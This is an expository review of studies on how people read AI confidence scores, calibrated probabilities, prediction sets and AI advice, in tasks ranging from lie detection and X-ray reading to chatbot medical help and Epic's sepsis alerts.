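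Duan and colleagues then calculated, for each uncertainty word, the value that best matched how often answers containing it were right. A hospital would find a table of these values more useful than a table of what people take the words to mean, though it would have to make one for its own system and questions. The prompts in this experiment gave the models a list of uncertainty words, so the results may not apply to the words a chatbot uses unprompted. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), readings of hedged language also vary substantially between individuals, so even a better average would not show what one reader understands.

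### What a 30% chance of rain refers to

Stating a probability as a number makes its size clear, but readers may still disagree about what it refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues showed this in *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005) by asking pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what the forecast in the title meant. The choices were that it would rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. People could also explain the forecast in their own words.

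When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that it rains the next day in about 3 out of 10 cases when conditions are like today's. New York was the only city surveyed where a majority chose this interpretation. People in all four European cities judged it the least appropriate, and most often preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30% of the day.

Someone who thinks it will rain for 30% of tomorrow expects to get wet if she is outside all day, while someone who understands the forecast thinks it will probably stay dry. But the researchers asked people in the street about an imaginary forecast and did not test whether those who misread it made worse plans. New Yorkers may have done better because they had lived with such forecasts for decades, though the cities differ in many other ways.

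The same confusion occurs in medicine. Gigerenzer has described a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. The psychiatrist meant that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients would develop a problem, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters. An AI output could avoid this confusion by naming the group, as in "of 100 patients with this score, about 30 have the disease".

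### Whether calibrated scores change what people do

Calibrating a score does not always change how people use it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In one, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome after each one.

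Some participants saw an uncalibrated model's probabilities and others saw calibrated ones. A third group saw calibrated probabilities with a correction from prospect theory, an account of how people treat risks that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. According to the theory, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. If p is the stated probability, its weight in a person's decision is

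w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, a value that earlier researchers had estimated for Americans. With this value, people treat a stated 10% like 17% and a stated 90% like 79%. The correction inverts the function, so the display has to show about 91% to make people act as if the chance were 80%, and about 4.5% to make them act as if it were 10%.

Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's ratings followed the predictions. In both experiments, adding the correction to calibration made ratings follow the predictions significantly more closely. Neither change affected how much people said they trusted the model.

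Calibration may have had so little effect partly because the original model was already fairly well calibrated. Its probabilities missed the true rates by about 9 percentage points on average for rain and 6 for loans, and calibration reduced both errors to less than 1 point. Nobody could reliably notice that improvement in 20 cases, so the result doesn't show that people would respond just as little if a badly miscalibrated model were corrected.

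Nizri and colleagues tested whether the prospect-theory correction made people's ratings rise and fall with the predictions, not whether it improved their decisions. The corrected display is also no longer calibrated, because events shown at 91% happen about 80% of the time. If an operation is worthwhile only when the probability is above 85%, a doctor who sees 91% would operate even though the real probability is about 80%. The correction could help people who judge probabilities by feel, but it would mislead anyone who uses the displayed numbers in calculations.

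The review by Nizri and colleagues shows that earlier experiments on displayed confidence conflict. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing a model's confidence helped people match their trust to its performance, but did not by itself improve the decisions people and the model made together. Barbosa and colleagues (2022) showed class probabilities alongside labels for pictures of animals and found no significant improvement, and in some cases more scepticism. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people made more accurate decisions when a display overstated the model's confidence. Overstating confidence can help when people give good advice too little weight, but it would do harm if the advice were bad or people already followed it too readily.

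### Confident accusations

The content of an AI's judgment about a person may also affect how people respond to its confidence. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 volunteers short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, half of them true and half containing lies. Alongside each account, a slider showed the verdict of an invented lie-detection AI, from 50 points towards "lie" to 50 points towards "truth", with more confident verdicts further from the middle. Participants gave their own verdicts on an identical slider. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and its verdicts matched those rates.

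Participants placed their sliders an average of 19 points closer to "truth" than the AI did when its verdict was "lie", but only 5 points closer to "lie" when its verdict was "truth". The distance between their sliders and the AI's grew as the AI's confidence increased, especially for "lie" verdicts. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people usually assume others are honest and that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences.

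The word "reject" in the paper's title is stronger than this measure supports. If the AI's rating is 5 points from the middle towards "lie" and a participant stays in the middle, their ratings are 5 points apart. If the AI's rating is 45 points towards "lie" and she moves 20 points in the same direction, they are 25 points apart, although the AI has influenced her more. Some of the increase in distance at higher AI confidence may therefore come from people following the AI only part of the way. The difference between accusations and "truth" verdicts is better evidence of reluctance to accuse, because both covered the same range of confidence.

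Participants lost accuracy by departing from the good model. Their verdicts separated lies from true accounts with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone. With the poor model, both people and the AI performed close to chance.

But the researchers assigned the AI's stated confidence at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. Participants who discounted high confidence therefore lost no useful information, although they couldn't have known this. Their mistake was to reverse too many of the accurate model's verdicts, whatever its stated confidence.

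The result may also depend on whether people ask for the AI's prediction. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024) in which people who chose to see a lie detector's prediction were more likely to follow it when it predicted a lie than people who were shown the prediction automatically. A police officer who requests a score may be more like the people who chose to see the prediction.

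### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

A confidence score helps a user decide when to follow an answer only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration doesn't ensure this. A system that is right 66% of the time and attaches 66% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores, like the base rate the clinic told every patient, don't help a user decide which answers to accept. Another system attaches 95% to all its right answers and 85% to all its wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but a user who learned to accept only the answers marked 95% would never accept a wrong one.

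Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this second property metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it with a version of the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Developers can often repair calibration afterwards by relabelling the scores. In the example, they could relabel 95% as 100% and 85% as 0%. Relabelling could not improve the sensitivity of the system that attaches 66% to everything. That would usually require changing the model itself.

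Li and Steyvers tested how much sensitivity helps people. They asked 110 American volunteers to watch animations of coloured dots and say which of four colours was the most common. After answering, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the right one. Each person did this 100 times with one of five simulated AIs.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
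|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Among the AIs that were right 66% of the time, those whose confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones helped people more. The AI in the last row was right only 55% of the time, but people did better with it than with any of the three AIs that had higher accuracy and lower sensitivity.

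Suppose, for example, that an AI is right 55% of the time and its stated confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A person can follow it when it is right and use her own judgment in the other 45% of cases. If she is right in 57% of those, her overall accuracy is 55% + 45% × 57%, or about 81%. If she instead always follows an AI that is right 66% of the time but gives no sign of when, she will be right only about 66% of the time.

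The benefit depends on the person having some ability at the task, because someone who is guessing should just follow the more accurate AI. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but the differences were statistically significant. The larger doubt is whether users could learn which scores to trust without seeing the right answer after every case. For example, a doctor who sends a patient home may never find out whether the AI was right about the patient.

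### What people think language models know

Chatbot users often have to judge a model's confidence from its prose. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers and explanations that models gave to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers.

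People generally overestimated how often the model's answers were right. Petridis and colleagues report that longer explanations raised people's confidence whether or not the answers were more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

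The model therefore already contained the information they needed, but its usual prose did not convey it. This remedy works only if the model's internal confidence is a good guide to whether its answers are correct. The questions also had definite answers, which participants often did not know. A specialist reading about her own field could check more of the explanation, and its length might sway her less.

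### How a prediction set works

A system can show a prediction set, a list that contains the true answer at a chosen rate, instead of one answer with a confidence score. The most common way to build one is conformal prediction, which can use any model's scores, even badly calibrated ones.

Suppose a hospital wants sets that contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time. It takes nine past patients who were not in the training data and whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. For each patient, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. The result is large when the model did badly. In order, the nine results are

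0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.33, 0.45, 0.62, 0.91.

With n past cases and a target rate t, the hospital multiplies n + 1 by t and rounds up. Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so it takes the eighth value, 0.62, as its limit. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose value is at most 0.62, which means a probability of at least 38%.

For the earlier patient, with probabilities of 55% for a benign cyst, 40% for a tumour and 5% for an infection, the prediction set would contain the cyst and the tumour. For a patient with a 90% probability of a cyst, it would contain only the cyst. If no diagnosis reaches 38%, the set is empty, which a designer should treat as a warning.

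The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the nine old ones, her value is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are put in order. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains her true diagnosis. Even a poor model reaches the target rate, but its sets are longer and less useful.

The 80% is an average over many possible groups of past patients. The rate a hospital gets from one group will vary around 80%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for a group of nine patients and about 1.3 points for a group of 1,000.

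The argument also fails if new cases differ from the old ones. Suppose a new scanner makes the images harder for the model, and 35% of patients now have a value above 0.62 for their true diagnosis. The sets will contain the right diagnosis only 65% of the time, while the screen still shows 80%.

Even when the promised rate holds, it is an average over all patients. A rate of 95% could mean 98% for the nine-tenths of patients with common diseases and 68% for the tenth with rare ones. A doctor who took "95%" to mean that this patient's diagnosis was almost certainly on the list could be badly wrong if the disease was rare. If the developers never included a patient's condition among the possible diagnoses, no list will contain it.

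### How people use prediction sets

Experiments with prediction sets have mostly tested whether the sets help people choose better answers, rather than how people understand the guarantee. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which volunteers labelled images, emotions in short texts, and names in sentences. Some saw conformal sets, which were short for easy cases and long for hard ones. Others saw lists of a fixed length with the same guaranteed rate of containing the right answer. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. Since both kinds of list had the same guarantee, one likely reason is that the varying length ruled out more answers in easy cases and showed people when a case was hard.

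Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues found a less favourable result in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). In their online experiment, people labelled easy images no better, and sometimes worse, with conformal sets than with the model's top answer or a fixed-length list. The sets had some advantage on images unlike the model's training images, especially when the sets were short.

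The two results are compatible because Cresswell and colleagues compared sets with fixed lists, while Zhang and colleagues also compared them with a single answer. A single answer is usually right on an easy image, where a list adds wrong alternatives, but it is more often wrong on an unfamiliar image, where a short list may contain the right one. The conformal guarantee may not hold for unfamiliar images, so a user who benefits from the list there still shouldn't rely on its stated percentage.

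Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested a stricter design in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), with 2,751 participants. Some had to choose an answer from the prediction set, while others could also choose one outside it. The first group did better, which suggests that people often had bad reasons for choosing an answer outside the set. This restriction would be dangerous in medicine because it would stop a doctor from recording a rare disease that the set had missed.

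### Volunteers and professionals

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public working for small payments. The average bonus in the loan experiment was 31 cents, whereas a real loan officer risks the bank's money and her own job. Loconte and colleagues' volunteers judged strangers they would never meet, whereas a fraud investigator has a case file and an employer who expects results. We can't tell from these experiments whether she might be less reluctant than the volunteers to accuse someone, or more reluctant if she has to defend the accusation in court.

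Professionals' knowledge also changes how they interpret the statement. People assign a higher probability to the same word when the event is common, and a cancer specialist who reads "likely malignant" knows how common malignant tumours are in her clinic. The average probability that people assigned to "likely" in experiments where they read the word alone may therefore predict her interpretation poorly.

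Experts don't necessarily interpret probabilities better. In a study by Hefter and colleagues, physicians did not do significantly better than students on probability problems. To find out how radiologists interpret a displayed 70%, researchers would have to test them on their own kinds of cases, under their usual time pressure, and check what they thought the number meant as well as what they decided.

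The studies of ordinary readers apply more directly to patients, defendants and benefit claimants, who often receive an output second-hand. A doctor may understand that a 30% risk refers to 30 of every 100 similar patients but tell the patient only "30%", and the patient may take it to mean something else.

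## Experiments on decisions made with AI advice

A patient can know exactly what a 30% risk refers to and still choose the wrong treatment, so other experiments test the decision itself. Researchers compare the performance of people who see AI advice with that of people who don't, and sometimes with that of the AI alone.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Sometimes the best decision is to give no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, that tested whether AI makes people less willing to hold back an answer. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know. Some participants, chosen at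 random, could also consult an AI model.

The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong, so that sensible reliance on a good tool couldn't explain a change in behaviour. They chose questions about details that people rarely write about online, because a model trained mainly on text tends to invent such details. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and participants with AI declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers instead. In that experiment, participants declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. The researchers counted even a hesitant "green?" as an answer, so these figures don't show how many people hedged.

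In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth and fifth, they saw a reminder of these payoffs before every question. The fifth also showed the AI's answer automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
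| Third (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across these three experiments, participants with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI. Extra guesses alone could not have lowered the number of right answers, so some participants must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Participants were also more confident with AI. In the third experiment, average confidence on a 100-point scale was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

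Financial incentives made participants with AI more careful. They asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in the third experiment, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the fourth. Their accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points higher. The incentives cost little, but participants with AI still did much worse than those without it.

Under the payment rule, declining a question loses nothing, and answering makes money on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants in the fifth experiment who saw the AI's answers got 14% of the questions right and about 79% wrong, which works out to an average loss of 39 cents over six questions. Those without AI lost about 4 cents.

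These results don't measure how often AI is wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions because they misled one model. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. We also don't know whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually correct, in which case answering would often be sensible. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and it did not test safeguards such as uncertainty labels or links to sources, as IBM Think notes in an article based on an interview with Capraro.

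Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such bad advice can't be sensible delegation, but that depends on what participants could have known. Someone who expects an AI model to be right about films 80% of the time has good reason to follow it, even with money at stake. However, the payments made participants rely on the model less without giving them any information about its accuracy, which suggests that some had doubts they hadn't acted on.

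### How well an ideal user would have done

To tell whether people used advice badly, we need to know how well anyone could have done with the same information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) use an ideal user as their benchmark. She knows how reliable each piece of information is and combines the pieces using Bayes' rule. On average, advice can't make her decisions worse, because she can ignore it.

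Suppose a person and an AI each judge 100 yes-or-no cases. The person gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. They give the same answer in 70 cases and are right in 60 of them. In the 30 cases where they disagree, the AI is right in 20 and the person in 10. An ideal user with no other information would follow the AI every time and get 80 right.

Now suppose the AI shows low confidence in 12 of the 30 disagreements, and the person is right in 8 of those 12. The ideal user trusts her own judgment in those 12 cases and scores 84. If real users score 75, they get 9 more cases wrong than the ideal user because they use the advice badly, which training or a better display might fix. The other 16 errors come from the limits of the information, so only a better model or more facts about each case would help.

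Choosing the wrong benchmark can make users look worse than they are. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 students to solve visual puzzles by picking the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation of it, and could change their own answer after each. The researchers told the students that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

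| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Explanations raised the students' confidence but not their accuracy. Copying the AI would probably have gained the students very little, although the overall figures appear to show that they could have scored 76% that way. A set of puzzles ended once a student had disagreed with the AI four times, and the detailed results cover 206 disagreements. The AI was right in 108 of these (52%), and the students, after seeing its answer, were right in 103 (50%). The students' result is so close to the overall figure of 49.8% that the overall figures probably describe disagreements too.

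The 76% figure was a poor guide in any case, because it roughly averaged the scores of two AI systems, and each student worked with both. One system was right on 87.9% of a large test and the other on 10 of 16 puzzles. An ideal user would want to know which system she was using and how often it was right when she disagreed with it.

### When explanations help

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several forms of explanation: highlights of the parts of the input that mattered most, written explanations, and step-by-step reasoning that the model produces before its answer. An explanation can be clear and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer, and Sun warns that it may then give users unjustified confidence.

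Cohen and colleagues compared several forms of AI advice in two larger experiments. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten, and paid students for each correct answer. In the first experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles. Those without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Scores in these four groups did not differ significantly, whether students saw the AI's answer alone or also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of the image or the probability of each option.

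The other experiment gave 80 students logic questions from the American law school admission test.

| What students saw | Accuracy | AI errors they corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

In this experiment, the AI's explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. Students who saw them were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%, and the other groups would have scored higher if they had copied all of the AI's answers.

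One possible reason is that it is easier to check a verbal argument against a verbal question than a description of shapes against a picture. But the two experiments also used different models, and the probabilities were less useful in the logic test because the model often assigned probabilities near 100% to wrong answers. Each group had only 20 students, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors, so a written explanation does not replace checking an answer that matters.

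### Telling users where a model is weak

A user can't tell from a model's overall accuracy which answers to doubt. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested more specific warnings. They asked 272 Americans to judge from facts such as age, education and working hours whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant judged 40 people after ten practice cases and learned the right answer every time. The AI was right on 80% of the cases.

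| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer, and that the AI is 80% accurate overall | 79.6% |
| Answer, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Answer, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

For the last row, the researchers trained a second model to group people by how often the first model had been wrong about them. Only participants in the last two rows did significantly better than those without AI. The simpler confidence score worked about as well as the second model, so training the second model brought no clear added benefit on this task.

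The AI made eight errors in the 40 cases, which the researchers selected so that the displays warned of four errors and gave misleading reassurance about the other four. Participants who saw either display followed the AI's wrong answers less often when the display warned them, but more often when it reassured them. A warning system can therefore do harm when it misses errors. If the display had never cast doubt on a correct answer, a user who followed the AI except when warned would have scored 90%.

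Professionals can also find such displays hard to read. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a planning tool on 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. One version showed each forecast as a single line, a second added a shaded band to show uncertainty, and a third also showed how past forecasts had turned out.

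In all three versions, staff found about 94% of the days on which they needed to change the schedule. But they often chose the wrong days when asked which had the most or least certain forecasts. The band lowered their average confidence from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and adding past results brought it to 4.4. Lower confidence may have been appropriate, since the forecasts were uncertain. The band could do little to improve the decisions, because an overview on the screen already marked the days that needed action.

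The tool also suggested changes to the schedule. Staff accepted an average of 4.4 of six suggestions without explanations and 4.5 with them. Eye tracking showed that explanations drew their attention from the schedule to the suggestions. The median share of viewing time spent on the schedule fell from 71% to 64%. This could save time when the suggestions are good, but could also make bad ones easier to miss. The researchers did not measure whether the accepted changes made the schedule better.

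### Radiologists and their second opinion

Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the radiologists never saw the same patient twice. One smaller group read each patient's X-ray in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings, and another read each X-ray first without the AI's predictions and then with them. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

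The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. On average, the radiologists performed better when they were given clinical history, but not when they were shown the AI's predictions. An ideal user would have gained from both, since the AI's predictions did not use the history.

The radiologists did not ignore the AI. Their estimates moved towards its predictions, and they did better when it was very confident but worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes. We can write a radiologist's updated odds as

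new odds = own odds × L^w,

where L is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction and w is the weight she gives it. For an ideal user, w is 1, and L counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so that w was below 1. They also treated its prediction as separate evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the radiologist and the AI each put this patient's probability at 30%. The AI's figure corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. If the AI's evidence is separate from the radiologist's, the probability should rise to 62%. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence half weight reaches only 46%, but this is closer to the correct figure than 30%, so underweighting alone still leaves her better off than having no AI.

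If both estimates come from the same faint shadow, however, the AI's prediction adds no information and the probability should stay at 30%. A radiologist who gives the prediction full weight as separate evidence will reach 62%. If she treats patients above a threshold of 50%, she would then treat a patient she would rightly have left untreated without the AI.

The experiment used an older AI. Today's systems may predict better, which would raise the ideal user's score but wouldn't by itself stop radiologists from counting the same shadow twice.

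In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the same experiment to see which radiologists benefited from AI. If each probability is counted as a "yes" or "no", the radiologists agreed with the specialists on 90.09% of judgments without AI and 90.61% with it, or about 5 more in every 1,000. Those who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. This second result became statistically uncertain in several of Martin's alternative analyses. Even if it is sound, it doesn't prove that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

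### Doctors and patients with chatbots

A user has to ask a chatbot the right questions before she can use its advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 and their usual reference sources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual sources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But the researchers had written careful prompts for it, so the doctors who used GPT-4 may not have received advice as good.

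A second trial by Goh's team, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), found a benefit. In the trial, 92 doctors described how they would manage patients, which often involves weighing several acceptable options. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which could be a problem in a busy clinic.

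Chatbots helped members of the public much less. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Three language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used other sources of their choice.

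The ideal-user benchmark helps show where performance was lost. Some people left out symptoms that the model needed, so they received worse advice than it could have given. In other conversations the model mentioned the right condition, but the person didn't include it in the final answer. Software that asks about missing symptoms could reduce the first problem, while the second calls for clearer advice. A more accurate model would do little to fix either problem if people used it the same way. These trials used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

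A high detection rate does not guarantee useful advice either. A system that called every headline false would catch all the false ones and be useless. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's verdicts on political headlines. The model identified 90% of the false ones, but people who saw its verdicts were not significantly better at telling true headlines from false. This does not necessarily mean they used good advice poorly, because an ideal user would also need to know how often the model was wrong about true headlines.

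All these trials used written cases or invented tasks, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. In the simulated consultations described earlier, doctors without AI advice made the same mistakes so often that the harm from the AI was hard to measure. Records from working hospitals involve further problems, such as time pressure and repeated alerts.

### Pooled results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of this research, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It is now partly out of date because it covers studies published from January 2020 to June 2023, most of which tested older prediction systems. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. According to MIT Sloan (2024), combinations often fell short in decision tasks but showed more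 promise in creative work. They also tended to do well when people were better at the task than the AI.

People can do better with AI than without it and still score below "the better of the two". In the visual-puzzle experiment, students with AI got more than twice as many answers right as those without it, but most groups still scored slightly below the AI's 60%. An ideal user would at least match the better of the two because she would know which one to follow, which a real user may have no way of knowing at the start.

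*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, a follow-up from 2025, argues that researchers have neglected this problem and calls for experiments that help people learn to work with an AI and test whether they do. Two experiments that gave people the right answer after every case fit this argument. Participants who saw the AI's confidence in the income task scored higher than the AI alone, as did those who worked with the more informative AIs in Li and Steyvers' dot task. Neither experiment tested how people would do without this feedback, which doctors often lack.

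### Deciding who decides

If people combine AI advice poorly with their own judgment, one remedy is to have either the person or the AI decide each case alone. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this would be best for most of their X-ray cases, and that only a minority should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the prediction correctly with their own reading, many more cases should be decided by a radiologist with the AI's help.

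Such a division works only if someone can tell in advance where the person's judgment would help. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) tests a method for this on chest X-rays with eight leading models. The method finds groups of patients whom the models can't tell apart, then checks whether radiologists' judgments still help to predict who is ill. If they do, the radiologists have seen something the models missed, and those patients should go to them. A hospital would need enough confirmed diagnoses to find these groups.

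Cohen and colleagues tried a simpler rule on the visual puzzles. They used the AI's answer when the gap between its two highest probabilities was large and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. They applied the rule afterwards to the answers of only 20 students, so it might do less well on new cases.

The rule also let through more of the AI's mistakes. Students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves corrected 37.5% of them, compared with 31.2% under the rule. Per 100 puzzles, the rule prevented about 11.5 errors on questions the AI had right and added about 2.5 on questions it had wrong. If the AI's mistakes were missed tumours, and letting one through did more than about five times as much harm as an error on a case the AI had right, the rule would do more harm than good despite its higher accuracy.

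## Evidence from systems in use in hospitals, courts, welfare and policing

Unlike in most of these experiments, a mistake in a hospital, court or police station can kill a patient or put a suspect in jail. Researchers have studied decisions in these settings using institutional records and a few randomised trials, and journalists have documented some of the worst individual cases.

### Sepsis alerts

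Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can make organs fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The counts below are calculated from figures in the study's abstract, assuming an alert at any score of 6 or higher.

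| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Patients had a 12% chance of sepsis if the model issued an alert and a 5% chance if it did not. The base rate was about 7%, so doctors learned little from either result. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and doctors were already treating most of the patients it caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged hospital stays to find each one.

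The gap between the two AUCs came mainly from what each team counted as a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and treated a doctor's intervention, such as ordering antibiotics, as the start of the illness. The Michigan team dropped scores that came after a doctor had acted, because an alert is too late to help by then. A hospital buying an early-warning system therefore needs the Michigan team's lower figure, although Singh doesn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that it used a different definition.

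Those results no longer apply to many hospitals, which now use a second version that Epic released in 2022. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers set the alert threshold in each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

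That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan, 29 at a hospital in Oregon, 35 at one in Cleveland and 37 at a group of hospitals around Atlanta. A patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in Cleveland or Atlanta. The scores run from 0 to 100, so a nurse could easily mistake them for percentages. Each hospital system had tuned the model to its own past patients, so staff have to interpret a score using local results.

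The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new version can't score people reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. They made up 30% of all patients with sepsis at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of the total.

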